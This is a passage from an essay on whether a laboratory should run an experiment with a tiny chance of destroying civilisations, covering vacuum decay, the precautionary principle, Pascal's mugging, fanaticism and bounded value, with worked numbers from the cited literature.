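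In Kent's view, to be consistent with the rules that protect the public from radiation, the risk would have to be no more than about 10^−15 a year, even without counting future generations. If that standard scaled with the number of people at risk, the risk of an accident that would also kill a thousand other populations of the same size would have to stay below 10^−18 a year.

But Kent also stresses that these figures are limits, not estimates. A limit of 10^−5 means that the cosmic ray evidence cannot rule out a risk of that size, and the real risk may be zero. Both groups of reviewers had originally suggested that the limits alone showed the collider was safe. Jaffe and colleagues withdrew that claim in their revised version, which treats the theoretical arguments as sufficient by themselves. They argue that a strangelet would be dangerous only if several unlikely things were true at once,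 including that it had a negative electric charge, and that the assumptions needed to escape the limits do not make the danger any more likely. Their case for safety is good, but it rests on confidence in the theory, which is hard to express as a number.

That confidence should come from people with nothing to gain from the experiment. Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable limit before anyone plans the experiment, and including experts who have no stake in it. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* goes further, proposing that one group argue for the experiment's safety while another looks for flaws in the argument. It points out that scientists normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true, but that a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high when an experiment might destroy the planet.

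### Routes beyond the reach of light

None of the hazards considered in the collider reviews would harm a civilisation outside Ord's limit. The caution argument would extend to civilisations everywhere only if some effect could travel faster than light, or if we had a reason to care about more than the effects of our actions.

General relativity allows space itself to curve and stretch, and some physicists have wondered whether this could allow travel across boundaries that seem impassable. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, a paper on how long life could survive in an expanding universe, mentions that strong gravity might let life or information cross them, but only as a hope for the far future, not as a known mechanism. The laboratory's experiment could endanger other civilisations this way only if such a passage were possible, the experiment opened one by accident, and something destructive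 got through it.

The same paper raises the possibility of "baby universes" in which conscious life might eventually appear. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, has warned that creating a universe in a laboratory could cause enormous suffering inside it. For this to happen, a small region would have to be able to expand into a new space of its own without destroying ours, some civilisation would have to be able to produce the starting conditions, and the laws of physics inside would have to allow minds to evolve.

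Even then, a new universe would not harm any civilisation that already exists. Its creator would be responsible for any new civilisations in it, and whether that is a catastrophe depends on how good or bad their lives would be. Someone who adds up welfare and expects the lives to be good would count the new universe as an immense benefit. The possibility of laboratory universes therefore raises the stakes without showing that caution is better. If a new universe could be infinite, there is also the problem of how to compare infinite values.

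Our decisions may be relevant to distant civilisations we cannot affect, because their decisions may be correlated with ours. In a large enough universe there may be laboratories very much like ours, beyond the reach of any signal from us, where people face the same choice and reason about it in the same way. Our decision to go ahead would then be evidence that they go ahead too. For this to matter, their reasoning would have to resemble ours closely, and we would have to accept a decision theory on which people should choose the act they would most welcome learning they had chosen. On the more common causal view, only an act's effects count, so the distant laboratories are irrelevant.

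Accepting the evidential view makes the choice more important but does not usually change which option is better. Suppose there are M such laboratories, each with its own thousand civilisations in a region that does not overlap with the others. The total gain from running the experiment everywhere is then M times the gain from running it here. The multiplier applies to benefits and catastrophes alike, as it does with the extra branches in the many-worlds interpretation. Correlation could change the decision if only the harms were correlated, or if the regions overlapped, since a civilisation can be destroyed only once.

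### Which civilisations could be at risk

Only one of the three readings of "all possible civilisations" fits what physicists know, the one limited to civilisations that effects from Earth can reach. On that reading, a universal accident is possible if our vacuum is metastable and a civilisation can trigger its decay. The reading that includes every civilisation anywhere fails unless effects can spread faster than light. The widest reading holds only in part, because a bubble of decayed vacuum would also prevent new civilisations from arising wherever it reached, but could not affect possible civilisations elsewhere.

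The figure of 10^30 units therefore holds only if a thousand civilisations are within reach and each still has most of its value to come when the bubble arrives. The laboratory should multiply the value of one civilisation's future by the number of civilisations it expects to be within reach, then reduce the result to account for the billions of years that distant ones would have before the bubble reached them. Because there is so little evidence about how common civilisations are, the answer could be close to 10^27 or far above 10^30.

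Better measurements of the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, could settle whether the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum, since the answer depends mostly on that mass. *Destroying the universe* says a planned upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider should start providing better data in the early 2030s, and Strumia recommends a new collider that would produce top quarks under cleaner conditions. Theorists could also resolve their disagreement about whether tiny black holes would trigger vacuum decay.

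Some of the physicists whom Stone and colleagues surveyed wanted experiments on similar transitions in ordinary materials. *Giant Atoms Experiment Simulates The Scariest Way For The Universe To End* (Carpineti, 2026) reports on a simulation of this kind that agreed with the theory of false vacuum decay. Such work tests the theory of bubbles, but it cannot show whether we are in a false vacuum. That depends on whether the Standard Model still holds at energies far beyond the reach of any collider, and on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody has completed. A light enough top quark would rule out decay through the Higgs field as the Standard Model describes it, but some other field might still make our vacuum unstable.

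## Whether acting is more dangerous than refraining

The symmetry reply does not settle whether q exceeds r by 10^−24, the margin that would justify cancelling the experiment. Nobody can measure either credence, so any reason to think q is that much larger would have to come from more general evidence, such as the record of earlier projects and technologies.

### Destroying and protecting

Of the large changes an accident could make to the world, far more would harm a civilisation than help it. A civilisation needs many conditions to hold at once, and losing any of them may be enough to end it. Destruction can also be much faster than building. Jordan Stone (2025) points out in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that countries grew over thousands of years, but nuclear weapons could destroy them within an hour.

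This is a good reason to expect that a physical accident reaching every civilisation would be harmful. It is weaker evidence that q exceeds r, because r requires only that a catastrophe is on its way and that the experiment would stop it, not that the experiment creates anything. A stray physical effect is very unlikely to stop a catastrophe, but people can use what they learn from the experiment against a danger once they recognise it. Most of q therefore probably comes from the experiment's physical effects, and most of r from what people learn.

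The second contribution need not be negligible. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of an extinction that better science could prevent, and that a billion experiments would contribute equally to preventing it. Each would lower the risk by 10^−10, which is worth 10^17 units if humanity's future is worth 10^27. Adding 10^−13 to r would be worth the same amount. If q is 10^−12, the danger from the experiment is still ten times larger than this benefit, but the two would be equal under a slightly more hopeful guess about science.

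### The record of large projects

People who propose a project usually expect too much of it, partly because they choose whichever option looks best. Suppose five proposals would each lose one unit, but estimation errors make them look worth −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1. Even an honest planner would pick the last one, expecting to gain one unit, and would lose one instead.

The economist Albert Hirschman studied eleven development projects and concluded that planners underestimate the difficulties ahead but underestimate their own ingenuity even more, so unexpected benefits typically make up for unexpected costs. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested this on 2,062 large projects in 104 countries. On average, costs were 39% above the estimate and benefits 10% below it. With average errors, a project expected to cost 100 and bring benefits of 150 would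 cost 139 and bring 135. They had both cost and benefit figures for 327 projects, and the bad surprises outweighed the good ones in 78% of them.

Hirschman's pattern does occur. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% above the estimate. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) accepts that such cases exist but maintains that cost overruns and disappointing benefits are the norm. That may not hold everywhere. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that small studies of American regulation find many forecasting errors but no systematic bias. Companies sometimes invent cheaper ways to comply than predicted.

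These results are a reason to doubt the experiment's benefit of 10^6 units. They provide little evidence about q because they cover construction costs and first-year use, such as the number of passengers on a new railway, but not side effects. If the laboratory had overestimated its benefit tenfold, the gap that would justify cancelling would shrink only from 10^−24 to 10^−25. Optimism could also inflate r if scientists exaggerate the chance that their findings will avert a disaster.

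### Grant and Quiggin's model

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, show how a history of bad surprises could justify precaution by someone who cannot say what the next one will be. In their model, a decision-maker must approve or reject a project. She knows it would bring a benefit and might do minor damage, but she is unaware that it might do serious damage. Before deciding, she can pay for a study that would reveal any serious hazard.

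She cannot give a probability to a hazard she has not thought of. But if she has discovered in the past that she had overlooked possibilities, and has never found the opposite, she has inductive support for thinking that she is overlooking some now. Grant and Quiggin further assume that her experience gives her reason to expect *unfavourable* surprises, and that she has a "secure" option that cannot surprise her, which here is rejecting the project without a study.

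Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is 10, minor damage is 10, serious damage is 100 and the study costs 1. The project is equally likely to have the minor hazard or the serious one, and whichever it has causes damage with a probability of one in five.

| What she does | What she expects | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Approves without a study | 8 | −1 |
| Rejects without a study | 0 | 0 |
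| Studies, then approves unless the hazard is serious | 7 | 3 |

If she considers only the possibilities she can see, she will approve at once and lose 1 on average. The strong form of the precautionary principle, as Grant and Quiggin define it, excludes every plan that is open to unfavourable surprises. She must then reject without a study, because even a study may waste money. Grant and Quiggin show that this rule does better than maximising the payoff she can see only if maximising that payoff would lose on average. If serious damage were 70 rather than 100, approving at once would gain 2 on average, and the strong form would make her worse off.

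Their modified form allows a plan that is vulnerable to surprises if she can add a fallback that limits the loss. Studying the experiment first, while keeping the option to reject it, is such a plan, and it gives the best result in the table. This supports the proposal to study before deciding, provided the study is safe and can reveal what she has missed.

It is harder to show that the laboratory has a secure option. Grant and Quiggin call such an option essential, because without one the principle might exclude every choice. Cancelling the experiment is secure only if r is zero, and defenders of the symmetry reply deny that it is. If rejection in the table had an unseen average cost of 2, approving at once would be better than rejecting. The model can be used to decide what to do when surprises are mostly bad and mostly on one side, but the evidence that they are has to come from elsewhere.

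### Harms that people discovered late

Experiences like the Castle Bravo test of 1954 might lead someone to expect the worst. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. Nielsen notes in *Which Future?* (2026) that the excess alone was about 600 times the explosion at Hiroshima. The unexpected fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Nielsen also mentions asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, all developed by people who meant to help.

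Cases like these support a pessimistic induction that because past plans repeatedly led to harms nobody had foreseen, the next one probably will too. This is a strong argument for expecting some unforeseen harm from a new technology, but a much weaker one for expecting more harm than benefit, because a list of bad surprises leaves out the good ones. It also leaves out the predictions that were right, such as the calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Humanity survived every disaster on the list, so none of them is the kind of surprise that the laboratory fears. Our survival biases this record, which makes it less informative but does not turn it into evidence of danger.

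Michael Dickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, starts from Ord's estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Ord gives 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet, 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic. The dangers that people recognised most recently tend to have the highest estimates, and if that trend continues, there are worse dangers still to find. Scientists in 1930 could not have listed nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. Even after 1945, nearly forty years passed before anyone realised that a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter.

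Dickens is no more than 50% confident in this argument, and he considers several replies. One is that new risks may look worse only because people know less about them. Asteroids seemed a plausible way for humanity to die out until people took into account that our species had already lasted about 2,000 centuries. Dickens does not find this reply compelling, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. He gives more weight to the possibility that people will put much more effort into safety by the time new dangers arrive. In a comment, Stefan Schubert suggests that Ord's categories are broad enough to include most of what could happen, although they may contain unknown dangers.

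If Dickens is right, both q and r should go up. The experiment may set off an undiscovered danger, but so may some other technology if research doesn't reveal the danger in time. Climate science helped people recognise the danger of nuclear winter, and cancelling that research would have left the weapons in place. Ord's estimates suggest that technology as a whole has made the world more dangerous, because they put human-caused risks far above natural ones. But cancelling one experiment would not return humanity to a world without those technologies.

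### Unforeseen benefits

Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen argues that a deep enough understanding of nature is "intrinsically dual use", because people who learn to control a system can usually make it behave worse as well as better. Developing vaccines and developing pandemic agents, for example, use much of the same knowledge of viruses. On this view, the more an experiment could add to our knowledge, the more it could add to both q and r.

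Even research meant purely for protection can be dangerous. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* mentions technology for deflecting asteroids. Full protection against a large asteroid would require it, yet some people who worry about existential risk oppose developing it, because others could use it to send an asteroid towards the Earth. It would be a mistake to count only the disasters that research might avert, or only those it might cause.

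Good effects might also be as large as bad ones. In a comment on Stone's essay, Patrick Hoang suggests that altering fundamental physics or triggering vacuum decay could bring "annihilation or immortality", since it might supply unlimited energy. An accident can destroy at most the value that civilisations would otherwise have had, but a discovery might multiply that value. If it made every future ten times as valuable, the gain would be nine times the largest possible loss, enough to balance a catastrophe nine times as probable. So far, though, physicists have worked out only how the destruction would happen, and probably no one inside a bubble of decayed vacuum would survive to use the energy.

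### Whether ordinary surprises are evidence about cosmic ones

If surprises on a cosmic scale were bad as often as they were in Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's 327 projects, q would be about 3.5 times r. With r at 10^−12, q would exceed r by 2.5 × 10^−12, and running the experiment would carry an extra expected loss of 2.5 × 10^18 units. Even if there were only one chance in a million that the proportions carry over, and q and r were otherwise equal, the extra expected loss would be 2.5 × 10^12 units, or 2.5 million times the benefit. But an equally small chance that research protects civilisations more often than it destroys them would count just as much in favour of the experiment. With stakes this high, we should examine the analogy closely before using it to calculate expected losses.

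The argument that disappointing projects show acting to be dangerous has serious weaknesses. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein explain the disappointments by optimism, wishful reasoning and the need to win funding, all of which affect forecasts. A train that carries fewer passengers than predicted is therefore evidence about the forecaster, not about whether the vacuum is unstable.

Past surprises also differ in kind from an effect that could harm every civilisation within reach. Such an effect would have to sustain itself while spreading through empty space, which no known side effect of any technology has done. Castle Bravo released far more energy than its designers expected, but the reaction stopped when the fuel had burned or blown apart. Even a thousand more cases like it would give us little evidence about a process that never stops.

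Two lessons from ordinary projects still apply. People overlook possible outcomes at every scale, which is a reason to raise both q and r. Large random changes are also more likely to damage a complex system than to protect it, which is a reason to raise q by more than r if the experiment creates conditions new to nature. It is uncertain how far the value of the knowledge gained offsets this, and we cannot settle it from the record of ordinary projects.

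### Whether restraint helps if others act

The laboratory's caution may achieve little if many others are free to run the same experiment. Stone argues that humanity would be in this position after settling the galaxy. Self-replicating machines, strange matter or vacuum decay might destroy a civilisation of any size, and he thinks the dangers of this kind that nobody has thought of probably outnumber those he lists. Distant star systems would develop independently, and any one of them could start the catastrophe.

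Suppose each of 10^9 systems has an independent chance of 10^−9 per century of destroying all the others. The chance that everyone survives a century is (1 − 10^−9)^(10^9), or about 37%, and the chance that everyone survives ten centuries is about 1 in 22,000. If alien civilisations exist, they would add to the risk, and humanity could do nothing about most of them.

Ord, commenting on the essay, points out that spreading out also protects against local disasters. In his model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet, and survivors can resettle the planets that are lost. The risk of losing every planet in a century is about 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with six, at about 7 in a million, and then rises, reaching 63% with a million planets. Ord admits that the model is too simple and the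 numbers arbitrary, but it shows how settling more planets could first reduce the danger and then increase it.

The calculation assumes that the catastrophe is possible and that each system's chance of causing it is independent. If the laws of physics rule it out, a billion systems can try for ever without causing it, so a small credence that it is possible does not guarantee that it will eventually happen. If we split our credence equally between the catastrophe being impossible and Stone's scenario, our credence in surviving ten centuries should be just over 50%.

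Stone had drawn on the survey of physicists to put the probability that vacuum decay is possible at 50%. Lukas Finnveden objected in the comments that this figure concerned whether the vacuum is metastable, and that a civilisation might still be unable to trigger its decay. Stone replied, as some of those physicists had, that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything that physics permits. Finnveden gave a black hole of 10^100 kilograms as a counterexample. Physicists can describe how it would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms.

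Finnveden also thinks defence may be easier than attack. Someone attacking from another star has to concentrate energy on a small target that can move unpredictably. Such a defence might work against lasers and hostile machines, though not against vacuum decay. Another commenter, Buck, expects settlers to find ways of enforcing laws, for instance by sending AI monitors with them.

People also cannot escape simply by travelling apart. Jelle Donders had suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would escape each other's reach, but Dan Keys replied that speeds do not simply add together. Two probes that each travel at 0.7 times the speed of light move apart at about 0.94 times that speed, as measured from either one, so a signal from one can still catch the other. The expansion of space would separate them only after something like 20 billion years.

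In 2026 Stone put the probability that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day. He now thinks the danger arises because the actors in space are all three of powerful, numerous and free to develop different values. Changing any one of these features would reduce the risk. For example, a central authority could limit how much energy each system controls, or settlers could live in virtual worlds and be unable to affect anything outside them. But the authority might become a tyranny or cause the catastrophe itself. And if there are aliens, a civilisation that stays small may have no influence over what they do, so restraint could leave it in more danger.

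If one system among a billion abstained, everyone's chance of surviving the century would rise by only about 4 × 10^−10. If 10^30 units were at stake, this increase would still be worth 4 × 10^20 units, far more than the experiment's benefit. But the stakes cannot be that high if everyone faces a 63% risk of destruction every century, because hardly any civilisation would have a long future to lose.

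### How later dangers reduce the stakes

Thorstad makes this point with a model that he takes from Ord. Suppose each century of a civilisation's existence is worth v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r\*. (The asterisk distinguishes this risk from the credence r.) The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r\*)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

V = v(1 − r\*) + v(1 − r\*)^2 + v(1 − r\*)^3 + ... = v(1 − r\*)/r\*

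Suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk but cannot change later risks. The civilisation is certain to get this century's value, v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth V. The total is v + V, so the gain is v.

| Risk per century, r\* | Value of the future | Value if this century is safe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 5v | v |
| 1% | 99v | 100v | v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 1,000v | v |

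A higher risk makes protection more likely to save everyone, but it also leaves less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Thorstad concludes that people who believe existential risk is high in every century cannot use that belief to show that reducing it now has astronomical value.

If a civilisation has ten billion people, a century is worth about 10^12 units. With a risk of 20% per century, its future is worth 4 × 10^12 units, and the futures of a thousand such civilisations are worth 4 × 10^15. Cancelling the experiment would then be better only if q exceeded r by more than 2.5 × 10^−10, instead of 10^−24. If every century has the same value, the risk would have to be about 10^−15 per century for each future to be worth 10^27 units.

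Settling space could make later centuries far more valuable than this one. Thorstad finds that removing this century's risk gains v/r\* if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, which is 5v when r\* is 20%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 45v. Even faster growth would restore more of the original stakes.

Thorstad thinks the best way to reconcile high risk today with enormous stakes is to suppose that the danger will soon pass. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% from then on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v, compared with 0.1v in the basic model. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the figure falls to about 0.1v. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the danger will pass because societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose as they grow richer, so they should spend more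 on safety. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the dangers that most worry people come from new technology. Societies may also underspend on safety because each country would rather leave the cost to others.

Lasting protection is worth more than a single safe century. With r\* at 20%, halving the risk in this century alone gains 0.5v, but halving it in every century raises the value of the future from 4v to 9v, a gain of 5v. A discovery that protected people permanently, or a lasting agreement among all laboratories not to run dangerous experiments, could therefore count for much more than cancelling one such experiment. The model does not determine whether q is larger than r, but it shows why someone comparing them should ask how long each kind of protection would last.

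### Evidence that would shift q − r

Some of the most useful evidence would be about the experiment itself. As with the colliders, q should go down if the same process has already happened many times in nature where we could have seen the damage. It should go up if the experiment creates new conditions in which theory allows a self-sustaining reaction. r should go up if the results would help people detect or prevent a known danger, especially if no safer research could do the same.

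The credence q that *this* laboratory's decision causes the catastrophe also depends on evidence about other laboratories. If a second team will run the same experiment next year whatever this one decides, cancelling would only delay an accident inherent in the experiment, so q would be much lower. It would be higher if cancelling would persuade the other team to stop.

Researchers could test the pessimistic induction by choosing a large sample of experiments before anyone knew the results, recording what each team expected, and returning decades later to count the unforeseen harms and benefits, sorted by size. If the share of surprises that were harmful rose steadily with size, there would be some reason to expect the very largest to be harmful, though extrapolating to the loss of a thousand civilisations would still go far beyond anything in the sample.

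## Whether tiny chances of unlimited harm should count in full

Even excellent evidence about the experiment would leave q − r uncertain by far more than 10^−24. The caution argument's fourth premise is that a possible loss counts in full proportion to its probability, however small. If that is right, the uncertainty can still decide the matter. The premise is harmless for everyday risks. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or take steps to prevent them, and nobody should find this strange. But the premise also implies that a 10^−20 chance of 10^40 units is worth as much as 10^20 units for certain, which is much harder to accept.

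### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated powers. With two arrows, the number would be 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, it would be a tower of exponents, all threes, about 7.6 trillion levels high.

The expected number of deaths stays enormous however much someone doubts the stranger, at least if she gives a hypothesis less probability the longer it takes to describe. Adding an arrow to the stranger's number lengthens the description by one symbol, which lowers the probability only modestly but makes the number incomparably larger. Yudkowsky would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he had no solution. He worried about an AI that applied the rule literally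 and had no instinct to refuse.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a version with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. He would therefore lose one happy day and gain an expected 100. Because he thinks that happy days add up without limit, he hands over the wallet.

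In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader asked why refusing to pay the mugger should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger had said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The person who raises the alarm about the laboratory's experiment has no motive to lie and isn't asking for money, so her colleagues can't dismiss the worry by doubting her honesty. But they also have no testimony linking the disaster to running the experiment rather than to cancelling it, so any reason to think q larger than r has to come from elsewhere, such as the experiment's novelty.

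Paying a mugger also has the practical drawback of encouraging others. Fearing physical side effects doesn't make them more common, although a rival who wanted to stop the experiment could easily make up false ones.

The philosopher Dylan Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, shows that the problem can arise without any threat. His mugger first persuades a descendant of Pascal's that there is a one in a quadrillion chance that buying a pint of beer will save humanity. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but that still leaves a tenth of a life. (At the dialogue's 20,000 days per life, this is 2,000 days, though the mugger says two hundred.)

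The mugger then explains that every action carries some risk of extinction. Someone driving to one grocery shop might hit an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might put a future leader in a rash mood. But as with q and r, having a story on each side does not make the two risks equal.

### When the sum has no answer

More than the 10^30 units in the example could be at stake, because civilisations might be more common or last longer than assumed, and Ord's limit on how far effects can spread might be wrong. Suppose that for every whole number n from 1 upwards, the experiment has a probability of 10^−n of causing a harm of 10^n units. These probabilities add up to one ninth, which leaves an eight in nine chance of no harm. But each possible harm adds 10^−n × 10^n, or one unit, to the expected loss. Since there are infinitely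 many possible harms, the expected loss is infinite, and no finite benefit could justify the experiment.

Now suppose that equally large goods are as likely as the harms. The expected value becomes an endless sum of +1s and −1s. If we alternate them, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. The total rises for ever if we add two goods for every harm and falls for ever if we add two harms for every good, even though both orders eventually include every term. Nothing about the experiment determines which order is correct, so the expected value is undefined rather than zero.

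Harris Nover and Alan Hájek showed in 2004 that this can happen even when every probability is known. In their Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units when n is odd and pays 2^n/n when n is even. The chance of this is 1/2^n, so the expected value is:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

In this order the sum approaches about 0.69. Taking one gain and then two losses, as in 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 and so on, gives about 0.35. Other orders can give any number.

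Peter de Blanc proved a more general result in 2007. He considered an agent that values what it observes on a scale with no upper limit and gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its evidence. Under fairly mild conditions, the expected value of each of the agent's actions is undefined. As in Yudkowsky's example, a short computer program can generate numbers so large that the program's low probability cannot offset them.

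As with Taleb and colleagues' infinite ruin, the laboratory cannot compare its options if both carry an infinite expected loss, because infinity minus infinity has no well-defined value, as *Surreal Decisions* (2021) notes. The argument for caution then fails, because it requires running the experiment to be worse than not running it. Cancelling out the unknown effects also fails, because it requires them to add up to zero.

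The symmetry reply still works in one special case. If running and refraining carried exactly the same chance of every extreme outcome, we could compare them without calculating expected values. Because of its benefit of 10^6 units, running would be at least as likely as refraining to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes it as a general alternative to expected value. But q and r are probably not exact counterparts. If running makes the worst outcomes even slightly more likely, it no longer dominates, and refraining doesn't dominate either because it forgoes the benefit. On Tarsney's theory, the laboratory may then do either.

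### A chain of attractive trades

Someone who finds this absurd may say that tiny chances don't count in full. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why that is hard to maintain. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he keeps making similar offers, each for a ticket that is good for ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work.

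| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | about 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must accept one of three unattractive conclusions. A timid theory lets you refuse at least one such trade, however large the prize and however small the extra risk. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a large enough prize. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

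The same reasoning applies to losses. Cancelling the experiment means a certain loss of 10^6 units. Losing ten times as much with a probability of 0.999 seems worse, and so does each further step that multiplies the loss by ten and the probability by 0.999. After about 27,600 steps, the probability has fallen to 10^−12. Someone who agreed at every step would give up the experiment's benefit to avoid a one in a trillion chance of the final, much larger loss.

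By then, however, the possible loss has grown to about 10^27,600 units, not 10^30. To get from 10^6 to 10^30 in the same number of steps, the loss could grow by only 0.2% each time its probability fell by 0.1%. Each step would still lower the expected value, but few people would find it obvious that the step was a change for the worse. Fanaticism implies only that, for any given probability, some finite loss is large enough to outweigh the benefit. A fanatic could consistently run the experiment if she thought that 10^30 units was not large enough.

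### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In an example from Harris's *Summary* of the paper, you can donate £1,500 either to buy mosquito nets that will probably save a life, or to support a project to simulate brains that could carry on valuable lives indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but its possible benefit is large enough to give it the higher expected value, so fanaticism favours funding it.

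Wilkinson's main argument concerns an anti-fanatic who does not rank some risky option above a safe one. She is also unsure how much happiness there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option can affect. If her probabilities for that happiness are distributed in a certain way, the world's total value with the risky option stochastically dominates its total value with the safe one, so she ought to prefer the risky option. But she knows that if she studied the valley and learned the exact amount, she would stop preferring the risky option, whatever the amount was. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to hold a preference that any possible discovery would overturn.

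In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies that fanatics have the same problem. They must rank some gambles above every prize those gambles can pay. One example is the St Petersburg game, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. If one of two independent games of this kind has slightly higher prizes, a fanatic prefers it. But if she learned what it would pay, whatever the amount, she would rather play the other. So if we accept stochastic dominance, fanaticism conflicts with the principle that Wilkinson uses against his opponents.

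Russell also examines an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that, without fanaticism, which of two options is better can depend on events in distant galaxies that neither option affects. He shows that treating such events as irrelevant leads to a contradiction, even though their irrelevance seems obvious. In his example, the number of happy lives created by each of three lotteries depends on which toss of a coin first lands heads, and a separate bonus coin affects two of the lotteries.

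| Lottery | Lives if the bonus coin lands heads (first heads on toss 1, 2, 3, ...) | Lives if the bonus coin lands tails (first heads on toss 1, 2, 3, ...) |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8, ... | 2, 4, 8, ... |
| X | 1, 1, 1, ... | 3, 7, 15, ... |
| Y | 3, 7, 15, ... | 1, 1, 1, ... |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16, ... | 4, 8, 16, ... |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7. W creates one more life than X at each probability, so W is better than X, and better than Y for the same reason. If distant events were irrelevant, W here and an identical W in another galaxy would be better than X here and Y there, even though the two pairs create the same total number of lives in every case.

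These claims can't all be true, and Russell admits that he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. He can reject it and keep simple general principles, but only if he also accepts, for example, that distant galaxies matter or that there is a limit to how much value a galaxy can contain. In the laboratory's case, his reply removes two strong arguments for counting tiny chances in full, but it doesn't show that counting them in full is wrong.

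### A ceiling on value

If value has an upper limit, extra years or lives eventually add almost nothing, and the devil's later trades are no longer improvements. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* reports Robert Aumann's argument for such a limit. Without one, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for the slightest chance of winning it, even if she would die at once if she lost.

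Whether a ceiling would allow the laboratory to run its experiment depends on what the ceiling applies to. Suppose x units of welfare have a value of Bx/(x + B), which is close to x when x is far below B and never reaches B. Let B be 10^15, and assume that the civilisations within reach have 10^30 units to lose.

| What the ceiling applies to | Refraining is better if q − r exceeds |
|---|---|
| The size of the gain or loss that the choice makes | 10^−9 |
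| The value of everything that exists, with nothing outside our reach | 10^−39 |
| The value of everything that exists, with another 10^40 units outside our reach | 10^−24 |

If the ceiling limits the size of each gain or loss, the catastrophe counts as 10^15 units and the benefit keeps almost all its value, so the laboratory can tolerate a much larger q. If it limits the total, the world is already so close to the ceiling that another 10^6 units hardly improve it, while the catastrophe would remove nearly everything, so the laboratory should be far *more* cautious than expected value requires. Adding flourishing civilisations that no effect from Earth can reach returns the threshold to its original level. Beckstead and Thomas object to this odd dependence on distant galaxies, and the laboratory cannot find out what lies there.

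They also object that a ceiling makes people too afraid of small harms. Suppose one coin toss gives either 10^10 happy years or an hour of misery, and another gives either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 happy years were close enough to the limit, it would be wrong to swap the first toss for the second. They find a limit on badness even less plausible than a limit on goodness, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. A ceiling on goodness might therefore limit how bad it is to lose a thousand happy futures, but not how bad it is for an accident to fill the same space with suffering.

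### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

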